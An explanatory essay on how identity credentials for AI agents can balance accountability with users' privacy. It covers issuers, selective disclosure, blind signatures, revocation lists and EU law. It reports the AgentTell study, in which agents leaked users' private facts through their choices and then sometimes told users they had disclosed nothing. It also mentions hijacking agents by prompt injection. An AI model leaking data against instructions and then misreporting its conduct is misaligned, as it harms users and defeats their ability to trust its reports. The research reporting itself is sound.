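# Privacy and accountability in identity systems for AI agents

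## What an agent's credential says and who learns from it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on other systems for someone, without that person approving each step. Agents already book travel, fill in forms and pay for things. A company that receives a request from an agent often cannot tell who runs the software or what the person behind it has allowed. An identity system for AI agents provides some of this information. An organisation that the company trusts examines the agent, or whoever runs it, and signs a statement about the result. The agent then shows proof of that statement to the companies it deals with.

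Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to want an identity system for agents. If an agent overspends or discloses confidential information, deciding who is liable requires knowing which parties took part and with what authority. But a record of this is also a record of what the user has been doing. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, describes "a deep tension" here, because the traceability that auditors need also makes it possible to track users from site to site and build a sensitive profile of their behaviour.

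### One booking, from credential to purchase

In an invented example, one organisation has certified 40,000 travel-booking agents at four trust levels. A trust level is a grade for how far the organisation vouches for an agent or for whoever runs it. The agents at each level come in equal numbers from 50 regions.

| Trust level | Agents | Agents per region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 24,000 | 480 |
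| 2 | 12,000 | 240 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 72 |
| 4 (top) | 400 | 8 |
| All levels | 40,000 | 800 |

One of the 400 agents at the top level books a trip for its user, who has a medical condition and is going to a job interview. The user needs a flight that lands before ten on a Tuesday morning and a hotel room with a refrigerator for medicine. The user also wants the agent to confirm the interview slot on the employer's website.

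An agent's operator, which some papers call the "principal", is the person or organisation responsible for what the agent does. In this example, the operator is a small travel company, but a user who runs an agent on a home computer would be their own operator. The travel company runs its agent on the servers of a platform, a company that hosts agents for many users. Before the agent takes work, the certifying organisation, called the issuer or identity provider, checks the travel company and its agent and signs a credential.

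When the agent reaches the airline's website, the airline requires proof that a trusted issuer vouches for the agent. The airline is a relying party, meaning a website, service or other agent that checks a credential before granting access. Its server verifies the issuer's signature, confirms that the trust level is high enough and lets the agent proceed. An hour later, the hotel does the same.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, follows that check with two more: whether the user's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap. It also warns that some agents will arrive with no credential, because they click through the user's own browser session and look just like the customer.

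Payment involves more parties. Google's AP2, or *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider and a "trusted surface". The credential provider releases the means of payment, such as a card token, which is different from the issuer's credential. The trusted surface is a screen with no language model behind it, where the user reads and signs what they approve.

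When a user won't be present for a purchase, they sign a list of conditions in advance. The AP2 overview gives the example of two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent later assembles an order that meets the conditions, signs it with its own key and sends both documents to the merchant, who checks the order against the conditions and returns a receipt. The agent must show each party that checks an order only the conditions relevant to that order. If the list covered both a flight and a refrigerator, the airline would see the flight's price ceiling and arrival time but not the conditions for the refrigerator. However, one company may play several of the five roles, or all of them, and it then sees everything that passes through any role it plays.

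### Presentations, and what connects them

A credential is a signed statement about an agent or its operator. The signature lets anyone with the issuer's public key confirm that the issuer made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The example agent's credential might hold its trust level, its region, the travel company's name, a serial number and an expiry date.

A presentation is the proof that an agent derives from its credential and shows to one relying party. In the simplest design, it is a copy of the credential, so the airline and the hotel both receive the company's name and the same serial number. Other designs allow selective disclosure, in which the agent shows only some of the credential's statements.

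Even if a credential withholds its holder's name, other repeated information can link its uses. A credential is unlinkable if nobody can recognise two uses of it as coming from the same holder. A repeated serial number makes the uses linkable, and so does a repeated signature, because the signature is a long number that no other credential shares. Unlinkability may also hold against some parties but not others. A system may stop an airline and a hotel from matching their records, while the issuer can easily match them if it is notified of every check.

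An agent's anonymity set is the group of agents that an observer cannot distinguish it from, including the agent itself. If a presentation reveals only that this issuer certified the agent, the set has 40,000 members. Also revealing the agent's trust level cuts the set to 400, and adding its region cuts it to 8.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent could use one to convince the airline that it holds a valid top-level credential without handing over the signature, the serial number or the company's name. The airline would still learn that the agent holds such a credential, so it would know that it is dealing with one of 400.

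These sets contain agents, so how much privacy they give people depends on how many users share each agent. An agent that works for one person identifies that person almost as well as a name would. An agent shared by thousands of customers hides each of them, which makes it hard for a website to act against one abusive customer. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that stands for the account behind a shared agent and lets a site act on that account alone. This restores some accountability without revealing a name, but it also lets the site tell users apart again. In any scheme of this kind, if the value stays the same at every site, sites can combine their records to track a user across them.

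### Vouching, watching and naming

Designers often have a single organization vouch for an agent, monitor its actions, and identify its operator after harm occurs, even though these jobs require quite different information.

An issuer vouches for an agent before the agent acts, and needs evidence for each statement it signs, such as who operates the agent, which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. The issuer doesn't need to know where the agent goes afterwards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of vouching without evidence. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without any checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

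Certifying some statements about an agent requires examining its conduct. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed IDs for single instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. In one of their scenarios, a third party certifies during an interaction that nobody has hijacked the agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads. The third party has to read the agent's whole interaction history to do this, as they acknowledge, so certifying the agent also means monitoring it. They suggest that behavioural tests of the agent could be an alternative.

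To monitor an agent, a service needs to see its actions and a label that stays the same long enough to count them, but it does not need a legal name. The airline can do most of this alone on its own site. Monitoring is harder when an agent misbehaves in many places. In another scenario from the 2024 paper, an agent that gathers recommendations malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. Any one forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent then continues on other forums. If every service sees the same ID, the deployer (the company that runs the AI system for users) can receive complaints from all of them, recognise that they concern one agent, and shut it down.

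That is a good argument for a shared label, but linking records across forums is also how tracking works. Someone does have to match the complaints, but it would be enough for the deployer to do it, so the forums don't need to share a label.

An agent's operator is named only rarely, after the agent has caused harm. Naming the operator requires a record that ties the harmful action to one agent, a link from that agent to its operator, and the operator's legal identity, but no information about the thousands of bookings that went well. Even finding the right agent is difficult. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability law, starts from the problem that AIs have no bodies, can copy, split and merge, and often consist of several instances on several models.

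Chan and colleagues use scam calls to show how agent IDs could help trace a user. In their example, a user sets up an agent that creates helper agents at several deployers to make the calls. The telephone company stores each helper's ID with its call record, the police take those IDs to the deployers, and links between parent and child agents lead back to the user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit. Internet addresses might also lead the police to the user, though more slowly, and the scammer could use agents without IDs unless the telephone company requires them.

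In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call the link to a legal identity "identity binding". Someone authenticates an identity, then ties it to an agent or to the agent's actions. They treat binding separately from certification and from agent IDs, and they stress that a bound identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, much as internet providers share subscriber details in a criminal investigation. Somebody still has to collect the name, and thieves may steal it. Even the threat of exposure can deter whistleblowers, so Chan and colleagues do not think binding suits every use.

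Suppose the invented issuer did all three jobs and required every relying party to report what each agent did. It would know the travel company's name, the flight and the refrigerator, and the equivalent details for the other 39,999 agents. If separate organizations did the three jobs, the issuer would know the company but no trips, the airline would know one flight, and the organization that keeps the link between agent and operator would reveal it only after a complaint.

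Information can still accumulate in places nobody planned. South recommends that access tokens carry two identifiers, one for the user who delegated a task and one for the agent performing it, because many logs today record an agent's action as if the user had taken it. This is clearly better for auditors, but it also means that every service receiving the token gets an identifier for the user, whether or not it needs one. Flanagan, by contrast, points out that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

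### What an errand gives away

Trackers and data brokers already profit from the traces that ordinary browsing leaves. An agent's requests can reveal more because someone had to tell the agent what the task was for, whereas a person who looks at five airline websites doesn't have to give a reason. In Flanagan's example, the agent has instructions to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out. An observer of such requests could learn the user's purpose, the constraints on it and the decisions the user was willing to delegate, which is more than anyone involved in the sale needs.

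How much of this information the agent passes on depends partly on the message format. AP2's *a2a extension*, an earlier part of the payment standard, had a field for the user's wish in plain words, with the sample entry "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". That field could also hold a sentence about an interview. Version 0.2 improves on this with structured conditions that the agent can disclose selectively, but a hotel that reads "refrigerator required" can still infer why the guest needs one. Errands also expose other people's information. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of agents that fill in web forms, includes the contact details of the user's companions in the data for a single trip, and those companions may never have chosen to deal with an agent.

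Agents also reveal private information through their choices. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents on six recent models read a private fact on one website, such as the user's trade union, and then completed a task on another. The second site offered one option for each possible fact, such as registering through a particular union, and a general option that worked equally well. Although the user had told the agent not to disclose personal details, it picked the option that matched the fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. It picked any given option only 1.2% of the time when it had read a different fact, so a general preference for certain options does not explain the result. In about a third of the sessions where the agent revealed the fact, it then told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

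The test websites were simple and synthetic, and the disclosure rate varied widely with the kind of secret. Agents very often gave away the invented user's occupation and subscription tier but hardly ever the name of their health provider.

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on live shopping sites and found about five times as much irrelevant personal information in agents' clicks and filters as in the text they typed. That ratio is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one combination of model and software on Amazon (905 explicit disclosures against 182), and the same combination leaked more through text on eBay (58 against 28). The paper's results on remedies seem more useful to a designer. Telling agents to ignore irrelevant details raised the rate of oversharing from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small trial, whereas removing those details before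 the agent started improved its success at the task by up to 17.9 percentage points.

Observers outside the identity system can also learn about an agent's user. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested what an internet provider could infer from only the domains an agent visits and the times of those visits. Research agents visit 70 to 140 domains per query, and from that pattern the researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure. Over several sessions, they inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that domain names travel unencrypted, so it is avoidable, but changing the credential's design would not prevent it.

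A credential can link such pieces of information. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that outsiders could record agents' IDs the way they use cookies, and that attackers or governments might obtain a deployer's table of IDs and user accounts. In the invented booking, the airline knows of a passenger who must land before ten on Tuesday, the hotel knows of a guest with medicine to keep cold, and the employer knows of a candidate who confirmed an interview. If all three logs contain the same serial number, anyone who obtains them can see that the candidate is probably ill. If the logs contain only the trust level and the region, they still narrow the possibilities to the same eight agents, and two of those eight are unlikely to have been making arrangements for the same town on the same afternoon.

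## Deciding who needs to know what

In the invented booking, revealing the agent's region cut its anonymity set from 400 to 8, but no decision by the airline, the hotel or the employer depended on the region. The issuer may have had a good reason to record it, for example because regions license travel sellers differently. Everyone else received it only because it was already in the credential.

### A table of decisions

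A designer can catch this kind of leak early by starting from the decisions people have to make and working back to the data:

1. List everyone who deals with the agent or with the consequences of its actions, and write down what each of them has to decide.
2. Find the least information that settles each decision. One test is to remove an item and ask whether the party would ever decide differently without it.
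3. Write down who may hold that information and for how long. The period should end once nobody can reopen the decision.
4. Check what any two parties could work out by combining their records.

The table below shows one plausible result for the invented booking. The injured third party is a stranger whose hotel reservation the agent cancels by mistake.

| Party | What it decides | Least information needed | Who holds it, and for how long |
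|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whether to certify the agent, and at what level | The travel company's legal identity and evidence about the agent, but no trips | The issuer, until six months after the credential expires |
| Platform | Whether to keep hosting the agent | The travel company's account, the agent's use of the servers, any complaints that prove justified | The platform, until six months after the account closes |
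| Airline (search) | Whether to answer | Proof of a valid credential at the required trust level | Nobody: the airline discards the proof after the session |
| Airline (sale) | Whether to issue a ticket | The same proof, the user's permission for this flight and price, the passenger's name | The airline, for six months (the proof) or as long as travel and tax law require (the booking) |
| Payment firm | Whether to pay | The account holder's identity, the payee, the amount, the user's signed limit | The payment firm, until five years after the customer leaves |
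| Regulator | Whether an issuer or operator is breaking the rules | Totals of agents, complaints and withdrawn credentials, with names only in an open case | The regulator, until the case closes |
| Injured third party | Whom to claim against | Proof that this agent cancelled the reservation, and the travel company's name | Whoever keeps the link between agent and operator, for six months, releasing the name after a complaint |

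The airline has two rows because searching and buying need different information. If the agent searches 20 airlines and buys from one, the other 19 learn only that some top-level agent wanted a Tuesday morning flight. The twentieth needs a name for the ticket. That name should go in the booking rather than the credential, because the agent uses the credential with all 20.

The six-month periods are invented, but the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online marketplaces to keep traders' identity details for six months after the contract with the trader ends. Matching the periods matters more than their exact length, because tracing the cancelled reservation requires both the hotel's record of the agent and the record that links the agent to the travel company. If the hotel deletes its record after a month, keeping the other for six months won't help trace the reservation.

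Some parties can see much more than they need. The platform runs the servers the agent works on, so it can read about the interview and the medicine unless something prevents it. The payment firm knows the user's legal name and pays both the airline and the hotel, so it can reconstruct most of the trip even if the two companies' records have nothing in common. The table lists what these firms may keep, but contracts, encryption or a different division of roles must enforce those limits.

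The procedure also has a weakness, because each party will want to list more in its own row than it needs. A fraud team can always argue that one more item might someday reveal a pattern. It helps to ask how much a party would lose from a wrong decision. An airline that takes payment before it issues a ticket loses little by not knowing who runs the agent. An airline that holds seats without payment could lose more, but a deposit would probably protect it better than knowing who runs the agent.

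### Which of a website's needs require a name

Website operators have already had this argument about bots in general, including the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a way for bots to authenticate themselves. Participants disagreed early on about how far the work should go. To inform their discussions, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists six things that websites might want to do and considers whether each requires knowing the real-world entity behind a bot. The draft was an individual contribution with no formal standing, and it expired in October 2026, but its list is still useful.

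Rescorla and Barnes went through the same list in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026). In their design, a site learns that an issuer vouches for a bot but not which of the issuer's bots it is. The table compares the two drafts and splits Nottingham's entry on access control in two.

| What the site wants to do | Does it need a real-world party? (Nottingham) | Can an anonymous credential do it? (Rescorla and Barnes) |
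|---|---|---|
| Limit excessive traffic | No | Yes |
| Admit or refuse bots on a list | Yes | Only some versions |
| Admit bots that meet a criterion or pay | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Show bots different content | In most cases | Perhaps for bots in general, not for particular bots |
| Audit a bot's behaviour | Not necessarily, but later uses of the data may | No |
| Separate bots from people in statistics | No | Possibly |
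| Authenticate the site's own tools, such as uptime checks | Yes | No |

The BBC needs to know who runs a bot for some purposes but not for others. *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025) reported that bots made about 23% of requests to the BBC's main website and that some of them overwhelmed its smaller servers. Limiting each bot's requests would deal with the overload, and newer cryptography makes this possible without identifying the bot. But the BBC also complained that some bots present its journalism directly to their own users, few of whom click through to the BBC. A limit on requests would not help much there, because a bot needs to fetch an article only once. The BBC would have to know which company to block or negotiate a licence with.

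Allow lists are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a site may use a company's name as a stand-in for some other quality. An airline that admits only agents from four well-known companies might really want agents that somebody has tested. If so, it could require a trust level instead, which a new company could meet. This matters because, as Nottingham reports, some people fear that requiring every bot to authenticate would make new bots harder to introduce and could favour large companies.

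The two drafts seem to disagree about auditing. Nottingham thinks a site can often measure a bot's behaviour without identifying it, while Rescorla and Barnes leave auditing out of their design because the design prevents a site from linking a bot's visits. To check whether an individual bot keeps to the rules, a site has to recognise it when it returns. Proof of good standing isn't enough for this, but the site doesn't need a name either. It could use a pairwise identifier, which stays the same for one site and differs for every other. So when a party asks for an agent's identity, the designer should find out whether that party needs a property of the agent, a lasting label, or the name of somebody responsible.

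### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the second step of the procedure a legal duty. Under Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(1)(e) similarly limits how long anyone may keep data in a form that identifies people. Article 30 requires most organisations to record their purposes, the recipients of the data and, where possible, the planned deletion dates, so they must already record much of what the table contains.

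But what counts as necessary depends on the purpose. An airline that states its purpose as "preventing fraud" can try to justify collecting much more data than one that specifies the decision it needs the data for. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so publishing the operator of every certified agent would raise few problems under it for a travel company but serious ones for someone who runs an agent at home.

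The EU's definition of personal data may change. A 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU, which is still a proposal, would clarify that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person concerned. A forum that stores only an agent's opaque label might then hold no personal data, even though the organisation that can link the label to a person does. The airline would hardly benefit, because it stores the passenger's name next to the label.

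The European Union's main identity law is *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS. Regulation 2024/1183 amended it to require every member state to provide a digital identity wallet, which holds credentials for people and companies. The wallet must allow selective disclosure, generate pseudonyms and show its user a log of all transactions. It must also give issuers no information about how their credentials are used. This rules out a design that some designers favour, in which the issuer monitors credentials to catch misuse.

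Article 5a(16) adds that neither issuers nor anyone else may obtain data from the wallet system that lets them track or link a user's transactions, unless the user explicitly agrees. It also calls for techniques that ensure unlinkability wherever a service doesn't need to identify the user. Under Article 5b, relying parties must register, declare which data they intend to request, and request nothing more. They must also accept pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user.

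These rules would suit agent credentials well, but legislators wrote them for people and companies. The regulation requires a wallet's user to present data "under the sole control of the user", and it is unclear whether an agent that acts without approval of each step could meet that condition. The European Union does define "attribute" broadly enough to include permissions and the qualities of objects, so a travel company's wallet could conceivably hold a statement about its agent.

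The wallets are also late. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide them, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three that had done so by mid-September. In early December, a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), and the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. Digital rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) warned that the safeguards weren't ready and that the system could make Europeans easier to track. A designer can use the regulation's rules now but shouldn't rely on the wallets yet.

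Financial laws require some firms to identify their customers. Directive (EU) 2015/849, on money laundering, requires banks and payment firms to verify who a customer is when a business relationship begins and to keep the evidence for five years after it ends. US banks must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. These duties apply to the payment firm and concern the account holder. They don't entitle the airline to the same information or require the agent to have an ID.

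Agents do complicate one provision of the directive. Article 13 also requires a firm to identify any person who claims to act for a customer and to verify that person's authority. The travel company that operates the agent is a legal person, even though the agent isn't, so a cautious payment firm might decide that it has to check the company too.

The EU AI Act contains little that would help anyone trace the travel agent. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and both the companies that provide these systems and those that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 49 requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a database. But the Act doesn't list booking travel as a high-risk use, and a database entry wouldn't identify a particular agent, because it describes a product that may have thousands of running copies. Article 50 requires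 that people be able to tell when they are interacting with an AI system, but this doesn't cover an agent's interactions with a website's server.

### The case for making every agent traceable

*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that this gap undermines every other rule about agents. If nobody can attribute an agent's actions, regulators can't assess the risks or assign responsibility, and people can't contest what an agent has done to them. CEPS wants the EU to build a dedicated identity infrastructure that makes agents identifiable and verifiable.

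Timing is another good reason to record an operator's identity in advance, because nobody can collect it after the harm. The stranger whose reservation disappeared has no contract with the travel company and may never have heard of it. Blocking the agent does nothing for that person and barely inconveniences a careless operator, who can start another copy within seconds. A legal identity is much harder to replace, so a system that traces the agent to it gives the operator a reason to be careful.

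Many researchers and governments accept at least part of this argument. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is traceable identity. This principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and expiring credentials that an agent cannot transfer. These should let other parties verify whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute an action afterwards, and help someone intervene when an agent malfunctions.

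The US intelligence community's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, has called for "a common identity system" that covers agents as well as people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) likens this to a digital birth certificate. Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. Companies that sell security and identity products want more detailed records. Pindrop, which works on call-centre fraud detection, recommends continuous checks on behaviour and a "delegation provenance chain" that connects each human authorisation to the agent's later actions.

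*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the most practical case for giving agents their own identities. When people share their passwords with agents, nobody can prove whether the person or the agent acted. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. This is hard to object to, and it protects users as well as companies, because a user can then show that the agent made a mistaken purchase.

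But most of this support concerns agents inside organisations. Cossa was talking about government systems, and Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, describes NIST's project as one for enterprise settings. An employer already knows its staff and controls the systems they use, so an identifier for each agent tells it little about anyone's private life. On the open web, the same identifier would link a person's dealings with an airline and a hotel to their job application. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are the harder case, but its reason is that businesses have little control over these agents' identities and struggle to distinguish them from people.

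NIST hasn't settled the design question either, and has no final guidance yet. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February 2026, asked what information is essential to an agent's identity and whether it should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (which now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"), offers a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

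### The case for checking authority instead

A website usually needs to know more than the name of an agent's operator. An airline may know that a respectable travel company runs the agent, but not whether the user agreed to a €900 fare or whether somebody has hijacked the agent since the company deployed it. The airline can confirm the user's agreement by checking their signed permission. If the agent has been hijacked, a spending limit contains much of the damage, whoever the operator is.

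This is the better half of the "Know Your Agent" proposal, whose name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. The proposal isn't a case for anonymity, since Loosemore wants services to verify an operator's signature when an agent presents one. But it is also meant to work when software arrives with no evidence at all, by limiting the action itself. The service asks the person for a fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, issues a receipt, and provides a way to challenge or undo the result. In the invented example, nobody would have needed to be traced if the hotel had sent the stranger a confirmation request before cancelling the reservation.

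Loosemore acknowledges that little of this has been tried. Early payment schemes show how signed instructions and restricted means of payment might fit together, but no one yet knows whether the approach will work for benefits, health care or housing. It also won't solve every problem that AI brings to public services. When a commercial AI platform began filing objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality, the number of objections rose by 400%. Taxpayers may have fully authorized every one, in which case neither identity checks nor permission checks would have reduced the number.

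Rescorla and Barnes go further and treat a site's inability to tell bots apart as an advantage. A site that can't single out one company's bot can't block a competitor or charge an unpopular newcomer more. It would also have to treat a user's accessibility tool like any other bot with the same credential. The site can still reject every bot approved by a lax issuer, which gives issuers a reason to be strict.

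This approach has drawbacks, most of which the draft acknowledges. A site can no longer learn from its own experience which bots behave badly, so it depends on the issuer to find out. Attackers who try stolen passwords on many accounts become harder to spot. Where registration is cheap and the standards are low, one bot can collect several credentials. The draft also warns that it has not yet had significant security analysis.

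### Facts, values and one disputed entry

Part of this dispute is about facts. Those who want every agent to have an identity assume that harmful agents can be made to carry one. If the worst operators instead hide their agents in ordinary browser sessions, the loophole that Loosemore points out, a universal register will mostly list people who weren't going to cause trouble. Sites could refuse every agent without a credential, but only if they can tell which visitors are agents. Researchers could try to measure what share of agents declare themselves and how much of the harm comes from the rest.

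How much harm a site can prevent without knowing a name is also an empirical question. Sites seem able to prevent most of the harm from excessive traffic and unauthorised purchases this way. In the case of the cancelled reservation, once the confirmation has failed, the victim needs either somebody to claim against or a fund that pays regardless of who is to blame. Incident reports that recorded which piece of information resolved each case would help a great deal in answering the question.

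Better data won't settle who should bear the risk that remains. Stronger tracing better protects the stranger who lost a room, but it also makes many users' errands easier to follow. People also disagree about how much say a website should have over its visitors. Some people whose views Nottingham collected think sites deserve finer control after a flood of AI bots, while others see such control as interference with how users choose to read the web. Still others value bots as a check on powerful sites, though some bots are also powerful.

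Still, the two positions conflict mainly over one purpose of the Singapore principle, which is to let every counterparty verify the identity of the entity it is dealing with. The other purposes, attribution and intervention, can both work through a hidden link that somebody opens after a complaint. Even those who hold that only attribution has legal force could accept this, provided the link reliably leads to the operator.

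In the invented booking, a designer has to decide whether the airline's rows in the table should include the travel company's name. The airline can sell the ticket without it. Including the name would do limited harm if thousands of customers share the company's agents, and the company has little claim to privacy anyway. But if the same rule applied to people who run their own agents, all 20 airlines would learn a user's name from a search. The designer could reasonably require companies to show their names and let individuals keep theirs behind the hidden link.

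## Issuing credentials without watching their use

Someone who runs a travel-booking agent at home could hide their name from all 20 airlines it searches and still lose most of their privacy if the credential's issuer learned of every search. An airline learns little from one anonymous search, but the issuer already knows who operates the agent and could add each search to a file tied to that person's legal identity. The EU bans this kind of tracking for identity wallets, but the ban may not cover agents, so for now the design of the credential system has to prevent it.

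### What the issuer checks at enrolment

When the travel company applies for a credential, the issuer first has to confirm that the company exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. The issuer can usually do this by checking a business register and calling a director.

The issuer then has to establish that a particular cryptographic key belongs to this agent. The agent generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer. The issuer sends back a random number, the agent signs it with the private key, and the issuer checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the applicant controls the private key, but not that the key is held by the software the issuer examined. The platform could vouch for that, or keep the key in hardware that only this agent can use.

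The issuer writes the public key into the credential. Airlines can then run the same test with their own random numbers, so a copied credential is useless without the private key.

After enrolment, the issuer needs to hear only about events that might change its decision to issue the credential. For example, the company might close, release a very different version of the agent, have its key stolen or face a justified complaint.

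### How the issuer finds out anyway

The most obvious method is a login redirect, as in the "Log in with" buttons on many websites. The airline sends the agent to the issuer's site, where the issuer recognises the agent and sends it back with a token made out to that airline. The invented booking involves 20 airlines, a hotel and an employer, so the issuer would collect 22 entries, including one for the interview. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, lists this disclosure to a third party among the drawbacks of such logins in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026).

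Online token checks produce the same record. The agent gives the airline a token, and the airline asks the issuer whether the token is valid.

A signed credential removes the need for either, because the airline can check the signature itself with the issuer's public key. The airline can fetch that key long before any agent arrives. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines*, which cover digital driving licences in the US and Canada, describe a central list of licensing authorities' keys that a shop's reader can download in advance.

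The drawback is that every site now receives the same signature and public key. In *Enhancing Privacy in Decentralized Identity Management*, Cirkovic (2025) found this problem in Switzerland's electronic learner's permit. Driving instructors can verify the permit without contacting the road traffic office, but they all see the same persistent identifier and could use it to link a learner's lessons. Cirkovic's prototype derives a separate pseudonym for each service from one master identity, so services cannot match their records even if they collude.

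An agent can use a different identifier with each service, known as a pairwise identifier. How much the issuer can learn from these identifiers depends on who creates them. If the issuer creates them, as in many login systems, it can still connect them all. If the agent creates them but needs the issuer to certify each one, the issuer may still learn that the agent has begun using a new service, because the request comes on the agent's first visit.

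Revocation checks can also show the issuer where a credential is used. A thief who copies the agent's key can produce valid signatures, so the airline needs to check whether the issuer has revoked the credential. Asking the issuer about that credential would reveal that the agent is dealing with the airline. Browsers had the same problem with website certificates, and the IETF's *Token Status List* (2024) notes that checking a certificate online reveals the requested website to a third party.

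A status list avoids this. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a long row of bits, publishes the whole row, and changes a credential's bit to withdraw it. The airline downloads the row and looks up the position itself. The format is close to becoming a standard. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), which specifies it, had reached the final editing queue by November 2026.

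The position identifies the credential, as a serial number would. The airline and the hotel can use it to match their records, and either could keep it and check for months afterwards whether the issuer has withdrawn the agent's credential. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a credential is still valid without revealing its position, but the 2024 draft warns that such methods have trouble scaling.

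The last route is the timing of renewals. A credential that expires after an hour hardly needs a status list, but the agent must renew it every hour. If the 400 top-level agents each renew once an hour at random times, about seven do so in any given minute. If the travel agent renews just before it contacts the airline, and the issuer later sees the airline's log, the agent's anonymity set falls from 400 to about seven.

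Agents can avoid this by collecting credentials in batches at a fixed time each day, whether or not they have work. Each credential in the batch has its own key, signature and position in the status list, and the agent uses each at only one site. A batch of 25 would cover the hypothetical booking with three to spare. An agent that runs out must either reuse a credential, which links two visits, or request more, which reveals to the issuer that it is busier than usual.

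### Signing without seeing

Even with batches, the issuer knows which credentials it gave to which agent. If it obtained the airline's records, it could name the travel company. Blind issuance prevents this by having the issuer sign something it cannot read.

One version uses RSA, a common signature method. The issuer has a public key (N, e) and a private number d. The agent invents a random token, computes its hash h, and picks another random number r. The steps, all modulo N, are:

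1. The agent sends the issuer h·r^e, which looks random because r is random.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns h^d·r.
3. The agent divides by r. What remains, h^d, is an ordinary signature on the token.

The issuer never sees h or the finished signature, so it can't recognise the token when an airline receives it. It also can't write a trust level into the token, so it needs a separate signing key for each level. A top-level agent is therefore anonymous among the 400 agents whose tokens are signed with the top-level key.

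Apple has used one-time tokens on its devices since 2022. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) says they protect privacy and give websites effective rate limits, but objects that they require the manufacturer to control the user's device. An issuer of agent credentials could rely on its enrolment checks instead of device control.

Other limits are harder to avoid. Cloudflare points out that if a client receives 100 tokens and starts to misbehave after the first or second session, nobody can cancel the rest. The issuer doesn't know which tokens to put on a revocation list. It can refuse to issue more and wait for the old ones to expire, or replace the signing key, which would also void the other 399 agents' tokens. Websites also have no way to tell an issuer how well the holders of its tokens behaved. Newer designs with a hidden balance address some of these problems.

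### The "No Phone Home" dispute

In June 2025, a similar argument arose over digital driving licences. The international standard for them, ISO/IEC 18013-5, allows two ways of sharing data. In device retrieval, the phone passes the data straight to the reader. In server retrieval, the phone gives the reader a token, which the reader exchanges for the data at the licensing authority's server. In Biometric Update's *Server retrieval*, Ryan Williams of AAMVA says the authority could then see when someone used the licence, what data they shared and possibly the IP address.

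The ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025) reports that more than 80 organisations and experts signed a statement against such systems. In the opening paragraph, which Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back ‘No Phone Home’ Campaign Against Digital ID* reproduces, the signatories predict that if a system has the capability to track people, "even inactively, it will eventually be used". The ACLU also warned that an abusive government could stop people from using their IDs. Thirteen US states had already created digital licences, and another 21 had passed laws to allow or study them.

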